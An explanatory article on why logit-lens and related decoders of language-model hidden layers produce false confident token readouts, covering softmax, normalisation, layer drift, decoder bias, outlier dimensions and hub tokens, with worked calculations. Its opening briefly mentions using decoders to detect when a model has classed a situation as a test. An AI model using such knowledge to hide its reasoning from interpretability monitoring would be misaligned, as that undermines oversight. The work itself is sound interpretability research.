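# False confident readouts when the hidden layers of a language model are decoded into words

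## What does it mean to read an activation as words?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It turns a prompt into a prediction by passing activations, which are long lists of numbers, through dozens of layers. These numbers mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers use decoders, methods that turn an activation into a ranked list of words. Decoders help them follow a model's intermediate steps and look for things that don't appear in its answers, such as signs that it has classed a situation as a test. But a decoder always ranks some word first, even when the activation contains no word. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, shows why such readings work and how they go wrong.

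### From text to scores

A model works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and then sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it. The running total at one token position is the residual stream. If h_ℓ is its value on entering layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what that layer computes, then

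h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

After the last layer, two operations turn the vector into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size and weights its coordinates. The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for each vocabulary token, then multiplies the result. Every row yields one number, the token's logit, which is high when the vector points strongly along that row. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

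p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The probabilities always add up to one, and no entry in the vocabulary stands for "none of these".

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability over the tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A distribution that puts all its probability on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads it evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has about 15.6. The toy example has 0.64 bits, while an even split would give 1.58. A readout with low entropy looks confident, but its entropy would be the same if the tokens swapped probabilities with each other.

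### The logit lens

A model applies its unembedding only after the last layer. Since the residual stream has the same length at every layer, though, nothing in the arithmetic prevents anyone from applying it earlier. That is the logit lens:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. We call the output a readout. It is a list of tokens with their probabilities for one layer and one position.

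Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the vector reaching the unembedding in a normal run equals the hidden state h_ℓ plus the updates from all the remaining layers. They describe the logit lens as setting those updates to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing.

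Later layers add to the vector, so the readout can make sense only if the layers share a coordinate system, with the direction for "Paris" roughly the same in a middle layer as in the last one. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist pointed out that nothing in the architecture guarantees this in *interpreting GPT* (2020), the post that introduced the lens. A network could rotate the vector arbitrarily at each layer and still perform the same computation as GPT-2, and the lens would then return gibberish.

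Two features of the usual design and training still favour a shared coordinate system. Each layer adds its output to what it received, so passing the vector on unchanged is very easy to learn, while a change of coordinates needs some reason. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These features give reason to expect some continuity between neighbouring layers, but much less reason to expect that a vector from the first third of the network will fit a matrix that training matched to the last layer.

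### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The first trials used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the paper that announced GPT-3. nostalgebraist described three stages, some of which could be missing. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or register, and layers after those gave better guesses and refined them. After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and the model's final prediction was "oregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma, but the correct continuation was "billion".

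The early layers almost never decoded to the input. This was surprising because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores, so a token's starting vector decodes roughly to the token itself. The input disappeared from the top of the readout after a single layer, rather than fading gradually as the prediction took shape. The first layers then sometimes gave a naive guess at the next token and, about as often, a seemingly unrelated word such as "Garland". An addendum to the post qualified this by noting that the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, far from the top but higher than an arbitrary token would rank.

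Another trial used a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word rose to the top of the readout only in the very last layers. To copy the word, the network must have kept it available in some form all along, yet the logit lens did not show it in earlier layers at the position where GPT-2 had to predict it. A word's absence from the readout is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the information.

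The progression from nonsense to good guesses did not appear in every model. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design. They also got poor results on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. Some later users avoid the lower layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers because training does not optimize the intermediate states for decoding with the final unembedding.

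### A false readout

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, applied the lens to the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of its prompts concerns the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. (*R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers*, which reports similar tests, uses the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is".) To answer, the model has to work out that the planet is Mars. Mars is an intermediate concept, which means that the model computes it on the way to the answer but it appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

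In the upper layers the logit lens ranks "Mars" first and then "red", as one would hope. Below about 58% of the model's depth, the top-ranked tokens are "vah", "valea" and "general", which are unrelated to planets or colours. The lens still outputs them in the same format as "Mars", and a program that collects the top token at every layer would store them all together.

A human reader will probably discard "vah", but words that suit the subject are harder to judge. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for thirteen philosophy graduate students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. The token "steward" ranked high before the final layer gave "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The model may have passed through a stereotyped association, or "steward" may merely lie close to "pilot" among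 the rows of the unembedding. The readout is the same in both cases, and the participant was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from it.

A spurious confident readout is a token that ranks first with high probability but reflects the decoder or its standing bias towards certain tokens, not what the activation encodes. A word fragment that ranks first in a nearly flat distribution is also a poor reading, but its low probability gives some warning. That warning is missing when a fragment, or a plausible word, takes most of the probability.

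Sometimes the readout of a whole layer is in doubt because reasonable decoders disagree. Two other decoders insert a linear map between the activation and the unembedding. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, while the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average effect of an activation on later outputs. On the planet prompt, at depths between roughly 38% and 58%, the three decoders read the same activations differently. The logit lens gives fragments, the J-lens gives "color" and the tuned lens gives "red". Such a layer is underdetermined, meaning that its readout depends partly on the choice of decoder. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the three lenses almost never agreed on the top token. That could mean either that those layers hold nothing to read or that they hold something none of the three lenses can read.

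### What the model will output, and what it holds now

A readout can be used to predict what the model will output, or to identify what the activation contains at that layer, whether or not that content ever reaches the output. Whether the readout counts as false depends on which use is intended. The logit lens gives a single list, which researchers have often used for both.

The word that best describes what a model has worked out can be a poor prediction of the next token. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, runs the logit lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers displayed, the lens gives "been", "not" and "a", all of which can follow "has". After layer 26 it gives "spider" and "legs", and at layer 29 "eight". "Spider" is a worse prediction of the next token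 than "a", since hardly any sentence continues "the animal that spins webs has spider", but it is the best description on the list of what the model has worked out.

The same difference appears whenever a model retrieves a fact before that fact is needed to predict the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model already looks up stored facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, although neither is likely to be the next word. A decoder meant only to forecast the next word should therefore leave out "basketball" at that position, but one meant to list the activation's contents should include it. The review likewise distinguishes the raw, current contents of the residual stream from a best guess at what the final layer will hold,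 which also reflects what later layers tend to compute from that state.

The two questions also differ in how their answers can be checked. A researcher can score a forecast against the model's own output, on any text and without labels. There is usually no such standard for present contents. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by writing prompts whose intermediate concept they knew in advance and checking whether the word appeared near the top of the readout. That works for the Mars and spider examples, but in an audit of unfamiliar behaviour nobody knows the correct concept beforehand.

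Answering these two questions does not show whether the model uses the information it holds. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never reaches the top of the list. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

### Four kinds of misleading token

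Four kinds of tokens mislead readers of these lists, and they need different checks. One kind is noise, which has no discernible relation to the text, such as "vah" on the planet prompt or "Garland" in GPT-2.

A background token ranks high at a given layer whatever the text is about. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read the first layer of the open model Pythia-6.9B with the tuned lens. The ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top-ranked readouts, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those top-ranked first-layer tokens were no longer top-ranked at the last layer.

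An echo is a readout that repeats the token the model has just read. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers. The echo is accurate about the prompt, but a reader may mistake it for a prediction or an idea that the model has computed.

The readout can also show the final answer too early, in place of the steps that lead to it. On the planet prompt, the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the depth onward, while "Mars" ranks lower, if it appears at all. Comparing the readout with the output will not reveal this problem, because the model does go on to answer "red".

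## Why is the decoder confident when there is no word to read?

The logit lens normalises an activation, multiplies it by the unembedding and applies softmax to the resulting scores. Normalisation removes the activation's length, and softmax ignores how well the tokens match the activation in absolute terms, so the reader loses information that could have served as a warning. This leaves the angle between the activation and each token's row of the unembedding, which may mean very little in early layers.

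### Softmax always produces a winner

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the toy vocabulary with logits 5, 3 and 1, subtracting 100 from each gives −95, −97 and −99, and the probabilities stay at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Three tokens that match the activation badly therefore get the same probabilities as three that match it well, if the gaps between their logits are the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which explains how language models turn scores into text, warns against thinking that a token's probability depends only on its own logit.

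Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 10, 6 and 2 raises the top token's probability from 0.867 to 0.982, and halving them lowers it to 0.665. Chatbot developers use this effect when they set a model's temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. The ranking of the tokens and the evidence behind it stay the same.

In normal use, a model's output can show uncertainty by spreading probability over many tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe how very uncertain models fall back on the unigram distribution, which is how often each token occurs in text. Training produces this fallback at the model's output, but it doesn't push the model to produce the same fallback when the unembedding is applied to an activation from an intermediate layer, such as layer 10.

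Attention works under a similar constraint. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention over the earlier tokens, even when it has nothing useful to fetch from them. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) describes how Meta's LLaMa2 models learn to direct the excess to the marker at the beginning of the text, whose content interferes little with the next prediction. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. The logit lens has no equivalent sink in the vocabulary, so all the probability goes to ordinary tokens.

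### Normalisation removes the length

GPT-2 uses a normalisation called LayerNorm:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned weights and offsets for each coordinate. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. If x shrinks to a hundredth of its length, x − μ and σ shrink by the same factor, so the result does not change, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Before the learned weights apply, every vector has length √d, where d is the width of the residual stream, so a width of 4,096 gives a length of 64.

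The differences in length that normalisation removes can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, an attention head in layer 3 increases the length of the vector at the first token position from about 500 to 3,600, which is close to ten times the length at other positions.

The residual stream vector also gets longer with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reports that in the largest GPT-2 it grows by about 4.5% per layer on average, which makes it roughly eight times longer over 48 layers. The post's favoured explanation is that LayerNorm makes it hard for a layer to cancel what earlier layers wrote, but easy to overshadow it by writing something slightly larger. The logit lens reads an early vector before this growth, so content that would make up only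 an eighth of the final vector's length can determine the whole readout.

The lens will even decode vectors that are not activations. *SV-Detect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, applied the final normalisation and unembedding of GPT-Neo-2.7B to steering vectors. These are directions that researchers normally add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One end of each direction stood for machine-written text and the other for human writing. The study took the highest-ranked tokens for one end and the lowest-ranked for the other, so each vector gave two lists. The decoded tokens included "astical", "ermanent" and "ebted". The paper warns that tokens appearing at only one layer are likely to be artifacts.

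### Early layers use other coordinates

The logit lens relies on the layers sharing a coordinate system, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

Belrose and colleagues examined how far this holds in Pythia 12B. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. They then compared the matrices A and B of every two layers:

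similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

This is a cosine similarity between matrices, so differences in overall length do not affect it. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominate the raw comparison. Without them, the similarity falls smoothly as the two layers get further apart. The unembedding fits the covariance at the final layer, which also often differs sharply from the covariance at the layers before it.

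Covariance drift could mean that the direction for "Paris" has moved, but the matrices would also differ if the layers held different content in the same coordinates. Belrose and colleagues tested decoding more directly by applying the linear map that the tuned lens had learned for one layer to the others. Predictions became only slightly worse at neighbouring layers, but they deteriorated more where the covariances were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The logit lens in effect uses the last layer's map, which leaves its input unchanged, at every depth.

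Some activations may not match any word, whatever coordinates are used to decode them. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained models whose internal units respond to identifiable conditions. In the middle of the network, the units' outputs were illegible through the unembedding until a linear map for that layer rotated them back. Even then, only about half of the detectors in the feed-forward layers decoded to a recognisable category of words, and abstract concepts were most often left without a name. These models were specially built, so the proportion may not carry over to ordinary ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar result for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when researchers add them to its activations. Some of these vectors changed the model's behaviour but did not decode into words for the task.

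### What a random direction would score

If an activation's direction is unrelated to the unembedding, its angles to the token rows are close to arbitrary. A simple calculation with idealised vectors then illustrates how confident the decoder would be by chance alone, though it doesn't measure a real model.

Let x be the normalised activation, with length √d, and let w_i be the row for token i. Suppose that every row has the same norm (length) r. The logit of token i is then

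z_i = x · w_i = √d · r · cos θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between the two vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The two factors of √d cancel, so the logits have a standard deviation of r, whatever the width of the model.

Most of these logits are unremarkable, but softmax gives most weight to the largest. Among 128,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary of the Llama 3 models, about one should exceed 4.3 standard deviations (more exactly 4.32). The top logit is therefore about 4.3r. In softmax's denominator, e^z averages e^{r²/2} for bell-curve logits, so with V tokens

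p_top ≈ e^{4.3r} / (V · e^{r²/2})

At r = 1 this is about 75 divided by 211,000, or 0.04%. At r = 3 it is about 425,000 divided by 11.5 million, or 4%.

For larger r the formula fails, because the average of e^z then depends on logits so extreme that 128,000 draws rarely contain one. A few top tokens hold most of the probability. The change happens at around r = √(2 ln V), which is 4.85 here. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, connect this behaviour to the random energy model, which physicists developed to study disordered materials. In that model, greater variance in the logits is enough to concentrate the probability on a few classes, because the gap between the two largest logits grows in proportion to r. The gap is typically about 0.22r, so the top token gets about 1.25 times the probability of the runner-up at r = 1, and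 about nine times at r = 10.

| Row norm r | Largest chance logit | Typical probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 13 | 4% |
| 5 | 22 | about 20% |
| 10 | 43 | roughly half or more |

The activation is equally meaningless in all four rows of the table, and the same token ranks first each time, so the decoder's confidence comes only from scale.

In a real model, r must include the learned weights of the final normalisation as well as the length of the token rows. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found final-layer vectors with a length of around 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B, with little variation within each model. Without the learned weights, the models' widths would give lengths of 64 and 60. A token row of norm 1 therefore acts like r of about 2.2 in the Llama model and 5 or more in the Qwen model.

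Models' output logits suggest a similar scale. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) sorted the logits for each prediction and found that they fall roughly linearly with the logarithm of their rank. Over the top 500 tokens, the slope was about 1.6 in two trained Pythia models, compared with 0.2 before training and about 0.3 for bell-curve noise. The slope for noise is proportional to its standard deviation, so noise with r of about 5 would be as steep as the trained models' logits. The comparison is loose because part of the steepness in real predictions reflects what the model knows, but it suggests that the upper rows of the table are not the only realistic ones.

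A probability cutoff excludes chance winners only if the logits are small enough. *The Latin Substrate* counts a romanised word piece as present in a layer when it ranks first with a probability above 0.1. Under the random model, a typical chance winner would fall below that cutoff at r = 3 but pass it at r = 5. The study has further protection because it counts only romanised pieces and looks only at the last ten layers.

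### How strong real content has to be

The same calculation shows how much of an activation a real concept must occupy before the lens can find it. If the activation has a cosine of c with the row for "Mars", the logit for "Mars" is √d · r · c. To tie with the best chance match, it needs

√d · r · c = 4.3r, so c = 4.3/√d

At a width of 4,096, the required cosine is about 0.07. Squaring it gives the share of the activation's squared length that lies along the row, about 0.5%. At that strength, "Mars" would still rank below a random token about half the time. Weaker content would usually rank below meaningless tokens.

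Greater width makes real content easier to find, but larger logits do not, because the row norm r has cancelled. In the largest GPT-2, with a width of 1,600 and 50,257 tokens, the tie requires a cosine of about 0.10, or 1% of the squared length. In a model with a width of 8,192 and 128,000 tokens, it requires about 0.05, or 0.2%. A small part of a wide activation can therefore determine the top of the list, which is how the lens can find a single concept among everything else in the vector.

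Probability is a poor guide to whether content has passed this threshold. A real component with a cosine of 0.1 at width 4,096 would have a logit of 6.4r. The chance that any of 128,000 random rows would score as high is only about 1 in 100,000. Yet at r = 1 the token gets a probability of just 0.3%, because the other tokens together outweigh it. At r = 10, a token that wins purely by chance typically gets a probability of half or more, even though it is much weaker evidence than the 0.3% reading.

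### Where the random model is too simple

Real token rows do not point in independent directions. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) compared the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter a model, in various models. In RoBERTa-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.32, whereas random directions would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the rows of an unembedding all had a cosine of 0.32 with each other, their shared part would add the same amount to every logit, which would not change the softmax output. The remaining spread in the logits would be 0.82r, so the confidence in chance winners would be somewhat lower than in the table.

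But the rows don't share that common part equally. Cancedda found that one direction dominates the unembedding in LLaMa2, and that a token's position along it largely reflects how frequent the token is. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) also reports that a common direction encodes output probabilities. An activation that happens to lean in that direction raises the scores of many frequent tokens together, which the model of independent rows does not allow. This is one reason some tokens recur in unrelated readouts.

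Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, found 478 unused tokens with identical output rows in the open model MiniCPM5-2B. Every activation gives all 478 the same logit, so they count as a single candidate for the highest logit.

Rows also differ in length. In the input embeddings of the four models that Zhang and colleagues studied, ordinary tokens had median norms between 0.81 and 1.60, while rows that training never updated were much shorter, at about 0.23 in Qwen3.8-27B. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that early in OLMo-1B's training, the norms of output rows rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then declined for the most common tokens.

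These differences in length strongly affect which row gets the highest logit by chance. A row twice as long as the rest reaches a logit of 4.3r with a match of only 2.15 standard deviations, which happens about 1.6% of the time. If the vocabulary had a thousand rows of that length, one of them would almost always have a higher logit than every ordinary row. A row a quarter as long as the rest would need a match of 17 standard deviations and would practically never have the highest logit.

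An early activation still carries traces of the input token, as nostalgebraist noticed in GPT-2, so it isn't a random vector. The calculation therefore cannot predict which word will appear or how confident a particular model will be. It does show that the decoder can rank one word first, and give it a high probability, even when the vector has no content.

### How models regulate their own confidence

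Models themselves use the link between length and confidence. Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons, a small set of units in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. This seemed odd because weight decay should have shrunk large weights that did nothing.

The explanation lies in directions that the unembedding barely reads. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but its unembedding shrinks about a dozen directions almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these. Their output makes the vector longer without favouring any token, and the final LayerNorm then divides everything by the greater length. If the readable part has length a and the unread part length b, the logits shrink by a factor of

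a / √(a² + b²)

When the two parts are equally long, the toy logits 5, 3 and 1 become about 3.5, 2.1 and 0.7. The top token's probability falls from 0.867 to 0.77, but the order of the tokens stays the same. *INTRYGUE* (2026), later work on uncertainty in language models, compares the effect to raising the temperature.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, then did the same with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, fixing the divisor left only a small fraction of the effect. They also found entropy neurons in models from the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and LLaMA families.

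Baroni and colleagues removed the mechanism by replacing LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a fixed scaling and briefly retraining the models. In GPT-2 Medium, averaging out the three main entropy neurons had raised the loss before the change but had no effect afterwards. The average entropy of the model's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the model became overconfident. Given the size of this increase in confidence, the researchers suspect that other factors contributed. Confidence also depends on things other than length. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These neurons therefore could not explain why the models' confidence had changed.

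A logit-lens readout taken before the last MLP layer doesn't include any adjustment the entropy neurons make. Its probabilities therefore don't reflect the model's uncertainty, even when its top token is correct.

The error need not be towards overconfidence, because earlier layers also write into directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. Cancedda calls these contributions dark signals, and defines the dark part of the space as the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. In LLaMa2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long and almost entirely dark vector at the first token position. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it and write a prediction in its place. The model uses this vector as an attention sink, and filtering it out makes the model's predictions much worse.

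In between, most of that vector's length is in dark directions, which contribute almost nothing to the logits. Normalisation should therefore leave the readable part small and the readout flat, even though the vector is extremely long and the model depends on it. The effect is milder at ordinary positions, where the dark part averaged less than 0.75 times the length of the rest. At that ratio, the logits would keep about 80% of the size they would have without the dark part.

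## Why do the same irrelevant tokens keep appearing?

Some meaningless tokens come up again and again in readouts of unrelated text. If early activations pointed in random directions, the decoder would usually rank a different token first each time. Part of the decoder's error is therefore the same for every activation. This shared error has several causes, but because it is constant, researchers can measure it on ordinary text and correct for it.

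### Measuring the bias

Belrose and colleagues compared two averages over a large sample of text. One is the background readout q_ℓ(v), the average probability that the lens gives to token v at layer ℓ. The other, p(v), is the average probability of v in the model's final output. The decoder bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

bias_ℓ = Σ_v p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q_ℓ(v)]

The bias is zero if the model and the lens give every token the same average probability. Suppose a model with three tokens gives them average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the lens gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The bias is then about 1.2 bits.

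Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B has a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the tokens that the model tends to output get, on a geometric average, 16 to 32 times too little probability in the background readout, and other tokens get the excess. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although Pythia 12B is about 75 times larger.

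A bias this large makes it hard to treat successive readouts as a belief that the model updates on new evidence. As Belrose and colleagues point out, a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't change in a predictable direction. Anyone who knew the logit lens's bias could bet against its readout at a middle layer and profit on average without looking at the text.

A decoder can have low bias and still be uninformative. One that ignored the activation and always returned the model's average output would have zero bias, but it would rank the same token first at every position.

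### What later layers would have added

The logit lens leaves out the updates from all later layers. Those layers can learn to add roughly the same vector every time, and the model can come to depend on it. Leaving that vector out causes a similar error across texts, whereas the errors would vary from text to text if the updates averaged zero.

Let m_ℓ be the average of everything that the layers after ℓ add. Ignoring normalisation, a readout that leaves out m_ℓ gets the logit of token i wrong by w_i · m_ℓ, where w_i is the token's row in the unembedding. This error does not depend on the text. If m_ℓ would have raised the logit of "the" by 3 and lowered that of "Garland" by 3, leaving it out multiplies the odds of "Garland" relative to "the" by e⁶, or about 400.

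Belrose and colleagues' first correction was to add a learned constant vector b_ℓ to the activation before decoding:

DebiasedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

nostalgebraist had earlier tried a different repair for the GPT-Neo models, which was to keep the model's last layer as part of the lens. This restores one of the missing updates, but Belrose and colleagues report that it only partly recovered meaningful readouts. Restoring the last layer can also add noise. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens sometimes gave more noisy tokens when they included the last layer in its calculation. They suspect that this layer mostly calibrates next-token predictions and holds less meaning. Their standard J-lens therefore stops one layer earlier.

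### A few very large coordinates

Every coordinate of an activation affects all the logits. The jth coordinate after normalisation, x_j, adds x_j · w_ij to the logit of token i. A coordinate that is always large and always has the same sign raises the logits of the same tokens whatever the text is about.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues studied such coordinates in the last layer of eight models (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, 2025). They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value fell within the top 1% of all coordinate values by size. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of several thousand coordinates.

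Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing 36 random dimensions changed it by no more than 0.1%. When the researchers kept only the outliers, the number of different tokens the model predicted fell from 7,504 to 195, and "the" accounted for 15,272 of the 50,000 predictions. With 36 random dimensions, the model still produced about 7,250 different tokens.

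The outliers produce a default prediction. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to the logits of the tokens they promote as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. When a different token fits the context, the other coordinates outweigh the outliers.

OPT-13B is an exception to this pattern. With everything except its four outliers set to zero, it predicted "I" for 46,181 passages, even though the outliers' contributions to that token's logit nearly cancelled out. "I" may simply be what the model predicts when almost all of its values are zero.

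Macocco and colleagues did not test the logit lens, and most of the last layer's outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, which have their own. Their study therefore shows that a few coordinates can determine which tokens rank highest, but not which tokens they would promote at layer 10. Belrose and colleagues, writing about the lens, point out that outliers are spread unevenly across layers, so a decoder that depends on the last layer's outliers may misread layers that lack them.

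### Frequent tokens

Because LayerNorm adds the same offsets β to every vector, logit-lens readouts at every layer contain the same extra term, w_i · β. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that this term largely follows word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in GPT-2 small.

Some of the preference for common words therefore comes from the decoder rather than the activation. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, the vectors were almost at right angles to β before the model added it, so they had almost none of this preference until that step.

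The strength of the effect depends on the model. Removing β raised the KL divergence between GPT-2 small's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text from 0.14 to 0.83. In the largest GPT-2, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. Models that use RMSNorm usually have no β, so any preference for common words in those models must come from elsewhere.

The choice of decoder matters even more. The tuned lens decodes the first layer of Pythia-6.9B into very common tokens, but Gupta and colleagues found the opposite with the logit lens. In early layers, its top-ranked token was usually outside the 1,000 most frequent. Those less frequent tokens make up about 98% of a 50,000-token vocabulary, so a decoder that picked tokens at random would usually pick one of them. Gupta and colleagues give much the same explanation.

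They also argue that the common tokens in the tuned lens are the model's own early guesses, not a product of the lens. In their view, a model that has processed little of the context does best to guess frequent words. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- The tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the model's final output does.
- Training uses the same objective for every layer, yet common tokens dominate only in the early ones.
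- "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers after they retrained the lens with that word's weight in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000.

The retraining makes it unlikely that the lens ranks "the" highly merely because the word counted so often in training. But all three results would also fit a lens whose output depends little on its input in early layers. Such a lens would learn the model's average output as a constant, which would match the average probabilities and still put common words first at most positions. Reducing the weight of "the" might not change this much, because common tokens share a direction in the unembedding, so training on the others would raise "the" as well.

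Gurnee and colleagues found direct evidence of such a constant in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of the tuned lens's learned bias vector, which is the same for every input. When they removed that vector, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. Gupta and colleagues studied different models, so this result may not hold for Pythia. Still, it means that a frequent word at the top of an early tuned-lens readout is weak evidence about the activation.

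### Hub tokens

Frequent tokens also recur among the top predictions at the model's output. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) gave five models 50,000 short passages, listed the ten most likely next tokens for each passage, and counted how many lists each token appeared in. They called a token a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an even spread would put each token in about ten. In every model, at least one token appeared in more than 10,000 lists, and the hubs were mostly line breaks, punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "and".

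These hubs are useful predictions. When Pythia-6.9B ranked a hub first on one of the text collections, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% when it ranked another token first. So when the readout is used as a prediction, a token that keeps appearing is not necessarily an error.

Hubs can also arise without serving any purpose. Nielsen and colleagues found them in Pythia's predictions from the start of training, when they were only weakly related to word frequency. This relationship grew stronger during training. The logit lens decodes middle-layer activations, which training never matched to the unembedding, so hubs that are good guesses at the output may not be good guesses in the middle layers.

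### Long rows and echoes

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests another reason why some tokens keep appearing at the top of the list, while discussing why the J-lens shows English words when the text is in another language. English tokens may have slightly longer rows in the unembedding, perhaps because they are more common. Longer rows would make their logits vary more, so these tokens would be among the highest logits more often even if their average logit were no higher. The review offers this as a plausible explanation but does not test it.

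In the random model, a token with a long row can rank near the top by chance with a much weaker match. With 128,000 tokens, a token whose row is only 1.5 times as long as the rest would reach the top ten about 75 times as often as any other token.

Omitting the average update shifts a token's logit by a fixed amount, while a long unembedding row makes the logit swing further in both directions. A token with a long row will therefore often rank near the bottom as well as near the top. Subtracting its average logit would not help, because that average may already be zero.

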